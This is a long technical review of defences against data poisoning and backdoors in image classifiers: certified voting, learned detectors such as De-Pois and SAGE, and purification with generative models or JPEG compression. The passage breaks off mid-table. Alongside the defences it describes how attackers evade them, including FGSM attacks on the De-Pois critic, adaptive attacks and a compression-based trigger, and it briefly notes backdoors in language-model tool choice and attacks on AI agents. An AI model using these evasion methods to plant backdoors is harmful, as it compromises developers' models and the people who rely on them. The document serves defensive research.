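A standard attack on CIFAR-10 alters 500 of the 50,000 training images. DPA counts each altered image as two changes, so this attack makes 1,000. Half the test images are certified against at most nine changes, or four altered images. To certify a prediction against 500 altered images, DPA would need at least 2,000 networks that all agree, each trained on 25 images. Accuracy is already down to 44.52% with 1,000 networks.

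The gap is narrower for attacks that use fewer poisons. Souri and colleagues' diffusion-based attack sometimes worked with only 25 poisons, equivalent to 50 changes if the attacker alters existing images. With k = 250, Finite Aggregation with a run-off certifies 20.52% of test images against 50 changes, although the voting system labels only about 56% of clean images correctly. Attacks with a single poison, such as feature collision in transfer learning, are well within the certified range. DPA with 50 networks certifies 63.15% of images against three changes, out of the 70.15% it labels correctly.

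A certificate holds against any attack that stays within its budget, whereas Rezaei and colleagues describe empirical defences as caught in a game of "cat and mouse". The certificates that Levine and Feizi calculated in 2020 apply to the attack that Souri and colleagues published in 2024, and will apply to any later one, without new tests. But the proof doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds the budget, and the defender usually doesn't know how many poisons there are. When training on CIFAR-10 from scratch, few developers would give up more than 20 points of accuracy for protection against four altered images. The method is much more attractive for digits, where it tolerates 448 changes and keeps 95.85% accuracy.

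A trusted source of features could make certificates practical for harder tasks too. Levine and Feizi built a version of DPA for attackers who can change only labels. It learns features from all the images without their labels, then trains each voting model on a small share of the labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models with 50 labels each reached 89.02% accuracy together, and half the test images had certificates against at least 392 flipped labels. This gives no protection against clean-label poisons, which alter the images that the features come from. But if a developer had equally good features from images that no attacker could alter, ordinary DPA using them should tolerate a similar number of inserted images, or about half as many altered ones. That would be close to the size of the standard attacks. Other certified defences use diffusion models to remove small alterations before training.

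Partition-and-vote may also stop more attacks than its proofs cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the method to text and certifies a language model's choice of software tools when up to 0.5% of the training data is poisoned. In tests of practical backdoor attacks beyond the certified bounds, splitting the data and combining the models' outputs cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

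## Can a network learn to recognise poisoned examples from any attack?

Filters such as Deep k-NN and EPIC use hand-written rules to identify poisoned examples. A detector could instead learn to identify them from known poisons, but a defender who does not know the attack has none of its poisons to train on.

One option is to train the detector on an attack the defender can carry out. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) altered 500 ordinary photographs with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps until a classifier mislabels it. They turned the originals and the altered copies into feature vectors with ImageBind, a large public network, and trained a standard classifier to tell them apart. This detector sorted every held-out picture correctly, even after training on only 100 pictures.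 It also worked well on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step version of PGD, but detected fewer images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake.

That weakness matters for clean-label poisoning, where the changes are small by design. The PGD images had perturbations of up to 0.1 of the pixel range, about 26 out of 255, which is more than the limit in any of Han and colleagues' triggerless tests. Gupta and Passerone also made the images to fool an already trained classifier and did not train a model on them, so they weren't poisons in the strict sense.

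### Learning what clean data looks like

A detector can learn from clean data alone, without examples of any attack, and treat whatever looks unlike that data as suspect. In *De-Pois*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built such a detector from two generative adversarial networks (GANs).

A GAN is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator must produce more realistic images to fool it. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a class label, so the developer can choose which class of image to generate.

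De-Pois works as follows:

1. The defender collects a trusted set of clean examples, by default 20% of the training data.
2. A conditional GAN learns from the trusted set and generates more examples of each class. A further network, the authenticator, supervises the process. The generated examples and the trusted ones together form an enlarged clean set.
3. A second GAN trains on the enlarged set. The defender keeps its discriminator, which De-Pois calls the critic.
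4. The critic scores the trusted examples, and the defender uses these scores to choose a boundary.
5. The critic scores every untrusted example, and the defender discards those below the boundary. In one case the boundary was −0.9859.

The second GAN is of a type known as WGAN-GP, whose discriminator D gives a score on an open scale instead of a probability. Training adjusts D to maximise

average D(real) − average D(generated) − λ · average (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

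The first two terms push the scores of real and generated examples apart. The last term penalises the critic when its score changes too steeply or too gently at points x̂ between a real and a generated example, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The critic therefore learns a fairly smooth measure of how much an example resembles the clean set.

The De-Pois experiments covered four attacks: a targeted clean-label attack, label flipping, poisons generated by a GAN, and an attack on regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. The abstract reports averages above 0.9 for both accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of poisons found with the share of flagged examples that are poisons, but the averages in the detailed results are lower. Only the clean-label attack was targeted, and Deep k-NN mostly did better than De-Pois against it. The evidence for De-Pois as a general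 defence therefore comes mainly from attacks that damage a model indiscriminately.

The amount of trusted data also matters. Accuracy and F1 were still about 0.9 when the trusted set was 5% of the training data, but fell to about 0.7 when it was 0.5%. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, those shares would be 2,500 and 250 images.

A simpler test shows why clean-label poisons are hard for this kind of detector to catch. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) trained discriminators on the classes of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The discriminators detected every digit whose pixels had been changed by 0.3. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is about 77 out of 255, almost ten times a common clean-label budget of 8. They also confused digits with similar shapes, such as 1, 4 and 9, so they were unreliable at detecting wrong labels. The paper recommends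 them only as a first layer alongside other defences.

### An attack on the critic

The critic is itself a neural network, so an attacker can look for inputs that it scores wrongly. Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022), in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, did this on MNIST with FGSM, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases a network's loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(h(x), y))

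Here h is the network, ℓ is its loss and y is the correct label. The strongest version of the attack applied this step twice, first to mislead the critic and then to mislead the classifier behind it.

Anani and colleagues tested one attacker with full access to both networks and another who could see only their outputs. The second attacker trained copies of the two networks to reproduce those outputs, then used the copies to design the altered images. Anani and colleagues point out that many services would reveal the critic's decisions by rejecting some of a user's inputs.

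An altered image counted as a success for De-Pois if the critic rejected it or the classifier labelled it correctly:

| Attacker's access | Network attacked | Images the critic rejected | Overall success of De-Pois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Classifier only | 35.24% | 35.64% |
| Full | Critic, then classifier | 20.77% | 20.77% |
| Outputs only | Classifier only | 31.73% | 33.83% |
| Outputs only | Critic, then classifier | 21.19% | 27.14% |

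When the attacker had full access, the combined attack made the classifier mislabel every image that the critic let through. The paper's text reports a weaker attack than its table does, with De-Pois still succeeding about 30% of the time against full access and 40% against attacks built on copied networks. By either set of figures, the critic missed most of the altered images. It did little better against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, so being targeted does not fully explain its failure.

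But these images were changed much more visibly than clean-label poisons usually are. Anani and colleagues used ε = 0.7, or about 179 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, and warned that larger changes could disfigure the digits. With full access, the combined attack reduced De-Pois's success to below 40% at ε = 0.3, a smaller but still very visible change.

The experiment also measured only whether a trained classifier mislabelled the altered images, and did not train a model on them. A poisoner needs examples that pass the critic and also change what the model learns, and altering an example to pass could weaken that effect. The attack is good evidence that De-Pois is easy to evade, but it doesn't show how much damage the evading images would do if a model were trained on them.

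### When the trusted data contains poison

De-Pois and many other defences assume that the defender's trusted set is clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested five such defences by slipping a few poisoned or mislabelled examples into the set:

| Defence | Purpose | Bad examples in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
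| Frequency detector | Find images with a trigger | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poisons found | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Recognise backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% (guessing gives 50%) | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor from a model | 8 of 1,000 | Backdoor works 12.58% of the time | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor from a model | 30 of 1,000 | Backdoor works 18.83% of the time | 62.67% |
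| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.18% accuracy | 81.84% |

According to the abstract, these defences deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the trusted set is poisoned, and Han and colleagues repeat this claim for all five. In the table, only I-BAU failed below 1%, at 0.8%. Two others failed at exactly 1%, and Neural Cleanse failed at 3%. MW-Net still beat undefended training (69.99%) when a fifth of its trusted set was mislabelled. But one bad image among 100 was enough to make the frequency detector useless.

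Such contamination is likely if the trusted set comes from the suspect data. If an attacker has poisoned 1% of a large dataset, a random sample of 100 images has a 63% chance of containing at least one poison. Human inspection would reduce this only to about 58% if inspectors missed 86% of the poisons, as professional annotators did in Zeng and colleagues' study when attacks altered only the image. This was little better than guesswork, because a tenth of the images in the study were poisoned and flagging a tenth at random would have missed 90% of the poisons. When the attack changed the labels, the annotators found about nine in ten of the poisons. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images by mistake.

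Automatic selection was unreliable too. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing methods for picking the 100 cleanest pictures of each CIFAR-10 class. One method chose pictures close to the network's representation of a typical class member. When the Narcissus backdoor had poisoned a tenth of the dog pictures, all 100 dog pictures this method picked were poisoned. This fits the design of Narcissus, whose trigger makes a picture look more like its class to a network.

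Their own method, Meta-Sift, learns to find clean examples in the poisoned dataset itself. It starts from the idea that a model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones. The method therefore looks for a subset B of the data such that a model trained on B has the highest possible loss on everything else:

max over B of Σ_{i not in B} L(θ(B), z_i)

where θ(B) = argmin over θ of Σ_{j in B} L(θ, z_j)

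Each z is a training example with its label, and B must contain at least half the data. Trying every subset is impossible, so a small network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 according to its loss, and training adjusts this network along with the classifier. Meta-Sift repeats this several times, applying random crops, rotations and blurring to the images, and keeps the examples with the highest average weights.

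On CIFAR-10, it selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under each of 12 attacks, including feature collision and Narcissus. This took about eight minutes. Using these images, the frequency detector found 88.54% of the images with one kind of trigger, compared with 89.27% using a truly clean set and 44.88% using a random set.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Meta-Sift against two adaptive attacks. One added noise to make the poisons look ordinary to a model trained on clean data, and the other optimised the noise against Meta-Sift's own weighting networks. Neither got a poison into the 1,000 selected images, perhaps because the defender trains new weighting networks on the altered data. But the method assumes that poisons are a minority of each class, and it becomes less reliable as the defender selects more images. On traffic signs, it stayed highly precise against Narcissus only up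 to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. That is too few to train a good classifier, so the defender still needs another method to find the poisons or repair the model.

### Learning from two known poisons

SAGE, the filter by Han and colleagues, relies instead on its small verified set. For CIFAR-10, this set contains two poisons and two clean images from each of the ten classes.

A network trained on 22 images would memorise them. Han and colleagues therefore train a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate set of images in 100 classes. At each step, the program takes 800 images and treats the labels of 200 as known. It predicts the labels of the other 600 from their similarity to those 200, then adjusts the network to improve the predictions. The trained extractor places images of the same class close together in feature space.

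The defender then freezes the extractor and uses the same rule to compare each training image i with the verified images j:

ĝ_i = Σ_j exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j)) · g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j))

Here z_i is image i's feature vector, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and g_j is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. Training on CIFAR-100 also sets τ, which controls how much the closest images dominate the average. SAGE discards image i if ĝ_i is at least 0.5.

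Suppose that τ = 13, a value from one of Han and colleagues' tuning tests, and that an image has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the 20 verified clean images. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.9, then ĝ = 0.83 and SAGE discards it. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.7, then ĝ = 0.27 and SAGE keeps it. Because there are only two poisons and 20 clean images, SAGE discards the image only if its similarity to the poisons is higher than its similarity to the clean images by about 0.18 or more.

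It isn't obvious why this works. The extractor learned to group pictures by what they show, and a poisoned picture of a frog still shows a frog. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient-matching poisons are distributed much like clean images in feature space, yet SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average. The extractor must be responding to some trace of the attack, but the experiments do not identify it.

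### How SAGE compares with other filters

Han and colleagues tested three triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10. The ranges below cover their three perturbation budgets, with 500 poisons and 20 trials for each combination. Confusion training, one of the filters compared, trains a network on the suspect data mixed with deliberately mislabelled clean images, so that the network can fit only the poisons.

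| Defence | Feature collision: success | Bullseye polytope: success | Gradient matching: success | Poisons found | Images discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15–35% | 95–100% | 75–100% | – | – |
| SAGE | 0% | 0% | 0–5% | 480–500 | 769–995 |
| Deep k-NN | 0–10% | 0–20% | 5–10% | 19–219 | 205–406 |
| EPIC | 0% | 0–15% | 5–10% | 57–481 | 9,190–20,174 |
| Meta-Sift | 15–35% | 25–40% | 20–60% | 24–105 | 1,000 |
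| Confusion training | 5–20% | 25–70% | 10–15% | Not given | Not given |

Attacks succeeded least often against SAGE in every test, though it sometimes tied with other defences. It also found far more poisons per discarded image than the others did. Its clean accuracy was 92.6 to 94.3% in transfer learning, slightly below Deep k-NN and EPIC, and 89.8 to 90.3% when training from scratch.

The comparison with Meta-Sift is rather unfair. Zeng and colleagues designed it to pick a small clean set, but Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 images it ranked lowest and trained on the rest. The other filters also had no verified poisons to work from.

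Some results for training from scratch are hard to explain by filtering alone. Against gradient matching at the smallest budget, Deep k-NN discarded 205 images, only 19 of them poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 75% to 10%, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Deep k-NN reduced the success of gradient matching only from 25% to 21%. EPIC discarded about 40% of the images but only 57 to 60 of the 500 poisons, while discarding the same share at random would have removed about 200.

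Removing a few important poisons might stop an attack, since Yang and colleagues found that about 40 could be enough for it to work. But losing 205 of 50,000 images should not lower accuracy by five points. The filtered and undefended networks may have differed in some other part of their training, which could make every filter look better at stopping the attack and worse at preserving accuracy. Discarding the same number of images at random and retraining in the same way would have shown how much of the effect depended on which images SAGE removed.

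Backdoors were harder to stop. Each attack in the next table poisoned 500 images from one class. The three "Wicked" attacks use older triggers but poison the images that make the backdoor most effective. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and FLARE looks for unusual activity in all of a network's layers.

| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
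| None | 91.2% | 89.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 94.5–95.2% |
| SAGE | 13.1% | 27.2% | 46.2% | 34.0% | 92.8–94.9% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 90.2–94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% | 89.6% | 56.1% | 76.1% | 90.5–94.3% |
| Confusion training | 9.9% | 80.7% | 56.8% | 76.1% | 91.5–94.8% |
| FLARE | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 45.9–55.1% |

FLARE stopped the backdoors best but made the classifier unusable. Among the defences that left a usable model, SAGE did best on the three Wicked attacks and worst on Narcissus. A trigger that still works 13 to 46% of the time would be useful to most attackers, particularly those who can try more than once.

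On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes and 250 poisons, SAGE reduced the success rate of bullseye polytope from 30% to 10% without losing accuracy. It discarded 187 images, including 126 poisons. However, with only 20 trials, the attack's successes fell from six to two, which could easily be chance. In the same test, the attack succeeded 50% of the time against Meta-Sift, more often than with no defence, which suggests how noisy such small samples are.

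### How general is SAGE?

Han and colleagues use the same procedure for every attack. But the two verified poisons come from the dataset that SAGE is about to clean, so the filter always has samples of the attack it must detect. The experiments do not test whether poisons from one attack help to find those from another, so they don't show how SAGE would perform against an attack that nobody has yet caught.

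Finding the two poisons could be the hardest part. If 1% of the images are poisoned and inspectors catch 14% of the poisons, they would have to check about 1,430 images to find two. At the false-alarm rate in Zeng and colleagues' study, they would also flag about 130 clean images, and somebody would have to work out which two of the flagged images were poisons. Han and colleagues assume a forensic expert who can do this. They did not test what happens if a poison ends up among the verified clean images.

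The choice of clean images matters as well. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, the number of clean images that SAGE wrongly discarded rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. SAGE also needed about five verified poisons instead of two to find most of the remaining poisons.

Each success rate of 0% comes from only 20 trials, which puts the upper limit on the true rate at almost 14%. Bullseye polytope had no successes in 60 trials across the three budgets, which would lower that limit to about 5% if the trials were independent. The pooled trials are therefore stronger evidence of protection against this attack than any single result, but they cover only its published version.

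Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attackers but did not test one. They argue that an attacker would lack the extractor's parameters and could not predict which images the defender would verify. Lacking the parameters may not be much of an obstacle, because the extractor is an ordinary network trained on public data by a published method, and an attacker could train a similar one. Anani and colleagues' attack on De-Pois worked almost as well on copied networks as on the originals.

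An attacker could also make the poisons differ from one another, for example by combining several attack methods, so that two verified poisons would provide little information about the rest. Han and colleagues recognise that this would undermine SAGE's central assumption, and that hiding the extractor or the verified set would not prevent it. They expect more varied poisons to be individually weaker, but leave measuring that trade-off to future work.

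### Looking for what an attack needs

A detector might avoid some of these problems by looking for something that every successful attack needs. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a small group of poisons must pull training in a common direction to outweigh a much larger amount of clean data. Li, Xiao and colleagues argue that this pull should leave patterns across the dataset even when each poison looks normal.

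TraceGuard works on pictures with captions or other text. It uses public networks to turn both into feature vectors, but does not train a detector on them. Instead, it applies fixed rules to six measurements. One measures whether an example's text fits the texts of similar pictures:

S_i = (1/k) Σ_{j in N(i)} e(y_i) · e(y_j)

N(i) contains the k pictures most similar to picture i, and e(y) is the feature vector of a text. If a picture of a dog has a caption about cats, the most similar pictures mostly have captions about dogs, so S_i is low. Other measurements include how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and how much S_i rises when that phrase is deleted. TraceGuard ranks the examples in five ways and finds those near the top of several rankings. It chooses how many to discard partly based on where this agreement drops off, so the defender does not have to guess the number of poisoned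 examples.

Across 19 combinations of attack and model, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. In 13 of these combinations, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after retraining. Li and colleagues also compared TraceGuard with filters that discarded equal numbers of examples, and found that its results depended partly on which examples it removed. The evidence for TraceGuard is broader than that for De-Pois or SAGE, but it concerns a different kind of data, in which the text gives the defender something extra to check.

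Li and colleagues gave some attackers complete knowledge of TraceGuard, and in some cases it failed to detect their poisons. It also discarded examples from datasets that contained no poison, so every developer who uses it as a precaution loses some clean data.

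## Can generative models remove the poison and keep the image?

Filters discard some clean images and miss some poisons. Purification avoids having to choose which images to discard. The defender uses a generative model to redraw every training image, then trains on the redrawn images with their original labels. A clean-label poison depends on a small, precise alteration. Because the generative model has learned what natural images look like, it should redraw a poisoned picture of a frog without the alteration.

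Purification changes an image's pixels but not its label, so if an attacker inserts an unaltered copy of the target with the wrong label, the purifier returns a good copy that still has the wrong label. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested purification against a related attack, on a database of pictures that a model consults when it answers questions. Purification cut the attacker's control over the answers by 66 percentage points when the attack relied on altered pixels, but by only 4 points when it relied on wrong labels.

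### PureGen

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, built two purifiers. One is an energy-based model, a network G that gives each image a single number, its energy. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model itself produces. In the simplest version, an image's probability is proportional to exp(−G(x)), so natural-looking pictures have low energy. To purify an image x, the program repeats the step

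x ← x − Δ∇G(x) + √(2Δ) · ε

where Δ is the step size, ∇G(x) is the rate at which the energy changes with each pixel, and ε is fresh random noise. The gradient moves the picture towards a more natural one, while the noise disturbs fine detail, including the attacker's.

With enough steps, this process would erase all of the starting image, including the frog. Bhat and colleagues therefore stop after 150 steps when the classifier trains from scratch, and after 500 or 1,000 in transfer learning. For poisons with a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255, about 150 steps brought the poisoned image closest to its clean original.

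Their other purifier is a diffusion model. It first mixes the image with random noise,

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

and then removes the noise step by step. The noise drowns out the alteration, and the network restores the picture from what is left. Diffusion models normally learn to start from pure noise, 1,000 steps away from a clean picture. Bhat and colleagues trained theirs on only the first 250 steps. It could no longer generate realistic pictures, but it purified slightly better.

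Neither purifier needs examples of poison, so neither is designed for a particular attack. To defend CIFAR-10, they were trained on similar small images from another dataset. Training them on flowers or faces instead left the protection largely intact, though a classifier trained on the diffusion model's redrawn images was then less accurate. The purifiers mostly still worked when Narcissus had poisoned every class in their training data. The exception was the energy-based model trained on poisons with a budget of 16, against which the same attack succeeded 17.73% of the time instead of 8.73%.

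### Rounding to a codebook

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, replaced the repeated steps with a single pass through a network. An encoder turns a 32-by-32-pixel image into an 8-by-8 grid of vectors. The purifier then replaces each vector z with the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 learned vectors:

e = argmin over e_k of ‖z − e_k‖

A decoder redraws the image from these codes alone. Training rewards accurate copies, and a discriminator, as in a GAN, pushes the decoder towards sharp, realistic pictures. Without the discriminator, the copies were blurry and the classifier trained on them was less accurate.

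Rounding can remove a perturbation completely. Suppose the codebook has two entries, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and part of a clean image has the vector (0.9, 0.2). The attacker changes it to (0.8, 0.35). The altered vector is 0.40 from A and 1.03 from B, so the purifier still rounds it to A. The decoder then receives the same input as it would have for the clean image.

But suppose the clean vector had been (0.55, 0.5), only slightly closer to A than to B. A smaller change, to (0.45, 0.5), would switch the code to B, and the decoder would draw something different. Rounding therefore erases most small changes but enlarges a few. An attacker who knew the codebook could look for places where a small change switches the code.

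Each code takes nine bits, so the whole picture is reduced from 3,072 bytes to 72. This leaves little room for a hidden signal, but it also limits how much detail of the picture can be kept. Branch and colleagues still report a typical pixel error below about 2.6 out of 255, which is surprisingly accurate for so few bytes.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Branch and colleagues compared their purifier with earlier defences. Only the bottom row comes from their own tests, and the other rows repeat figures from Bhat and colleagues. The classifiers were trained from scratch, except in the bullseye polytope tests, where the developer retrained an existing network.

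| Defence | Gradient matching: success | Clean accuracy | Narcissus: success | Clean accuracy | Bullseye polytope: success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.84% | 43.95% | 94.89% | 46% | 89.84% |
| EPIC | 10% | 85.14% | 27.31% | 82.20% | 42% | 81.95% |
| Friendly noise | 0% | 91.15% | 8.32% | 91.01% | 8% | 87.82% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 90.00% | 1.78% | 92.94% | 0% | 90.40% |
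| PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 90.93% | 1.64% | 90.99% | 0% | 91.53% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% | 92.98% | 1.39% | 92.92% | 0% | 87.52% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 92.80% | 1.64% | 94.61% | 0% | 91.43% |

Bhat and colleagues used 100 poisoned datasets for gradient matching and 50 for bullseye polytope, so their results are more precise than those from 20 trials. With no successes in 100 trials, the attack's true success rate is probably below 3%. But fewer than half the attacks worked even without a defence. Gradient matching succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 75 to 100% in Han and colleagues' tests, so the purifiers faced a fairly weak version of the attack.

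It seems odd that PureVQ-GAN's accuracy is 1.8 points higher in the Narcissus test than in the gradient matching test, since the attacker altered 1% of the images in both. The two PureGen models scored almost the same in both tests. Comparing PureVQ-GAN with PureGen is also difficult because PureVQ-GAN learned from the CIFAR-10 training images, poisons included, while PureGen learned from other pictures. Branch and colleagues recommend redrawing test images before classification, which could remove a trigger at that stage too, whereas PureGen redraws only the training images.

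PureVQ-GAN is over 50 times faster than the multi-step purifiers. On CIFAR-10 this saves only a modest amount of time, because the energy-based version of PureGen purified the whole dataset in 15 minutes, while training one classifier took about an hour.

### Plain JPEG compression does almost as well

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, also works by rounding. It describes each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Poisons tend to consist of fine patterns. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) measured the effect on poisoned pictures used to teach an image generator a new object. The attacker's pixel changes clustered around two values before compression, but afterwards they followed a bell curve, like random errors.

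In the CIFAR-10 comparison, JPEG compression and the three learned purifiers all kept every attack's success rate below 2%. The learned purifiers' measured advantage is therefore mostly in accuracy, and the choice of JPEG settings exaggerates it. Bhat and colleagues tried four JPEG quality levels and picked a different one for each attack. For gradient matching, they reported results at quality 25, the harshest level, where the attack never succeeded and accuracy was 90.00%. At quality 50, the attack also never succeeded, and accuracy was 91.70%. At quality 75, the attack succeeded 2% of the time and accuracy was 92.73%, almost the same as with the energy-based purifier.

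A defender who doesn't know the attack has to choose one level for everything, though. Quality 75 let Narcissus succeed 18.28% of the time when the developer retrained an existing network, compared with about 2% for either version of PureGen. The learned purifiers also did better on harder datasets. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Test | No defence | JPEG | PureGen, diffusion | PureGen, energy-based |
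|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus on CINIC-10 | 62.06% (86.32%) | 18.89% (81.06%) | 4.76% (79.35%) | 7.73% (82.37%) |
| Gradient matching on Tiny ImageNet | 26% (65.20%) | 10% (60.01%) | 0% (50.50%) | 2% (63.27%) |
| Bullseye polytope, attacker knows the network | 98% (70.09%) | 8% (50.42%) | 9% (54.53%) | 6% (64.98%) |

The energy-based purifier had the best balance between stopping attacks and preserving accuracy in all three tests. In the third, it stopped about as many attacks as JPEG compression and kept accuracy 14.6 points higher. Bhat and colleagues reused their CIFAR-10 JPEG settings on the two larger datasets, so better settings might narrow the gap there.

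### Stronger perturbations and other triggers

The main CIFAR-10 tests with models trained from scratch used a perturbation budget of 8. Bhat and colleagues also strengthened the Narcissus attack, first by doubling the perturbation and then by poisoning 10% of the training set, which is every image in the attacked class. Their "alternating" purifier switches between short runs of the energy-based and diffusion models.

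| Perturbation and share poisoned | No defence | JPEG, quality 25 | Diffusion | Energy-based | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1% | 40.33% | 1.82% | 1.72% | 1.59% | 1.73% |
| 8, 10% | 96.27% | 16.95% | 6.38% | 52.48% | 3.75% |
| 16, 1% | 83.63% | 11.85% | 5.21% | 7.35% | 4.95% |
| 16, 10% | 99.35% | 79.28% | 69.38% | 77.50% | 53.79% |

Every purifier failed against the strongest attack. A likely reason is that redrawing leaves a faint remnant of the trigger, which the classifier can learn to rely on if it is in every picture of a class. The alternating purifier did best, but Bhat and colleagues tuned it on Narcissus itself, so its results are weaker evidence of how it would handle unknown attacks.

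Purification may also fail to remove a trigger that looks like part of the scene. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists stickers, glasses and slight warping of the whole image among the possible triggers. A good generative model will redraw a pair of glasses as glasses, which would leave the trigger in place. The main tests of PureGen and PureVQ-GAN did not include such triggers. Bhat and colleagues did show a few pictures with a plainly visible Narcissus trigger (a budget of 64). The energy-based model preserved the picture but did not remove the trigger well, while the diffusion model weakened both.

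Even a purifier tested on many attacks can still fail against a new one. *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2024) combines diffusion with a check for images whose predicted label changes as the model redraws them. Its authors report that it mitigated nine popular backdoor attacks with little loss of accuracy. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) then tested it on a new backdoor. On small versions of three image datasets, purification reduced the attack's success rate from 72–98% to 51–82%.

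### Attackers who know about the purifier

Branch and colleagues write that attackers "cannot bypass" the codebook, and Bhat and colleagues expect purification to make stronger poisons much harder to design. Neither group tested its defence against an adaptive attacker.

Results from attacks on trained models are less encouraging. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) altered online shop pages to mislead AI agents viewing them. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agents answered correctly 40% of the time when the attacker didn't know about it, but only 8.3% when the attacker did. According to the paper, earlier adaptive attacks also lowered the reported robustness of diffusion purifiers. A poisoner has a harder task, because the alteration must survive the purifier and then influence a training run that the poisoner can't fully predict. The task may still be feasible, particularly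 if the poisoner starts from better images, such as those Souri and colleagues made with a diffusion model.

Attackers have already adapted to compression. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) confirmed that saving poisoned images as JPEGs disables many invisible triggers, then designed a backdoor that exploits JPEG compression. JPEG encoders can keep more detail in some parts of an image than in others, so the attacker compresses the poisoned images with a particular pattern of sharper and blurrier regions, which serves as the trigger. The attacker chooses the compression settings in this attack, but a defender who compressed the images again would choose their own.

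One diffusion purifier has been tested against an attack designed to defeat it. *ECLIPSE* (2024) reports that its defence withstood this adaptive attack, but the poisons were indiscriminate, so the result does not show whether the defence would withstand a targeted attack.

### Larger images

The PureVQ-GAN experiments used only 32-by-32-pixel images. Bhat and colleagues tested images up to 64 pixels wide, from Tiny ImageNet. Evidence on ordinary photographs comes mainly from related problems. *DP²-VL* (2026) adds poison to private photographs to stop others from training a model to identify the people in them. JPEG compression removed only part of the poison's effect, and diffusion purification weakened it more.

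In *Poisoned-MRAG*, purifying 335,135 pictures with a diffusion model took about 23 hours on four GPUs, and accuracy without any attack fell from 82% to 70%. At that speed, a collection of 400 million images would take about 110,000 GPU-hours. A large developer could afford that much computing, but the loss of accuracy would be harder to accept.

### A certificate from noise

Diffusion models can also support a proof. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, adapted randomised smoothing, a technique for certifying a classifier against altered inputs. Their version adds noise to the training data:

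1. Add random noise of typical size σ to every training image.
2. Remove it with a ready-made diffusion model.
3. Train a classifier on the result.
4. Repeat with new noise, often more than 1,000 times, and let the classifiers vote on each test image.

If the classifiers usually agree despite all this random noise, a much smaller change chosen by an attacker can't overturn the vote. The certified radius is

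R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a cautious estimate of the share of classifiers that vote for the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With high probability, the vote stays the same for any poisoned dataset within distance R of the clean one. Vote-based certificates limit the number of altered examples, however large the alterations. This certificate instead limits the total size of the alterations.

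The guarantee covers only a tiny total change to the training set. If σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius R is 0.58, while changing every pixel of a single CIFAR-10 image by 8 out of 255 is a change of size 1.74. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin define the distance between two datasets as the sum of the changes to all images, so an attack that alters 500 images by 16 out of 255 can be about 3,000 times this radius. They trained 10,000 networks to compute the certificates, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. The guarantee does not cover backdoors, because a backdoor attacker also alters the test image.

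Denoising worked far better in ordinary attack tests than the proof suggests. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. The perturbation budget was 16, and the attacker knew the network's architecture but did not adapt the attack to the denoising.

| Noise σ | Bullseye polytope, transfer learning | Gradient matching, from scratch | Sleeper Agent, from scratch |
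|---|---|---|---|
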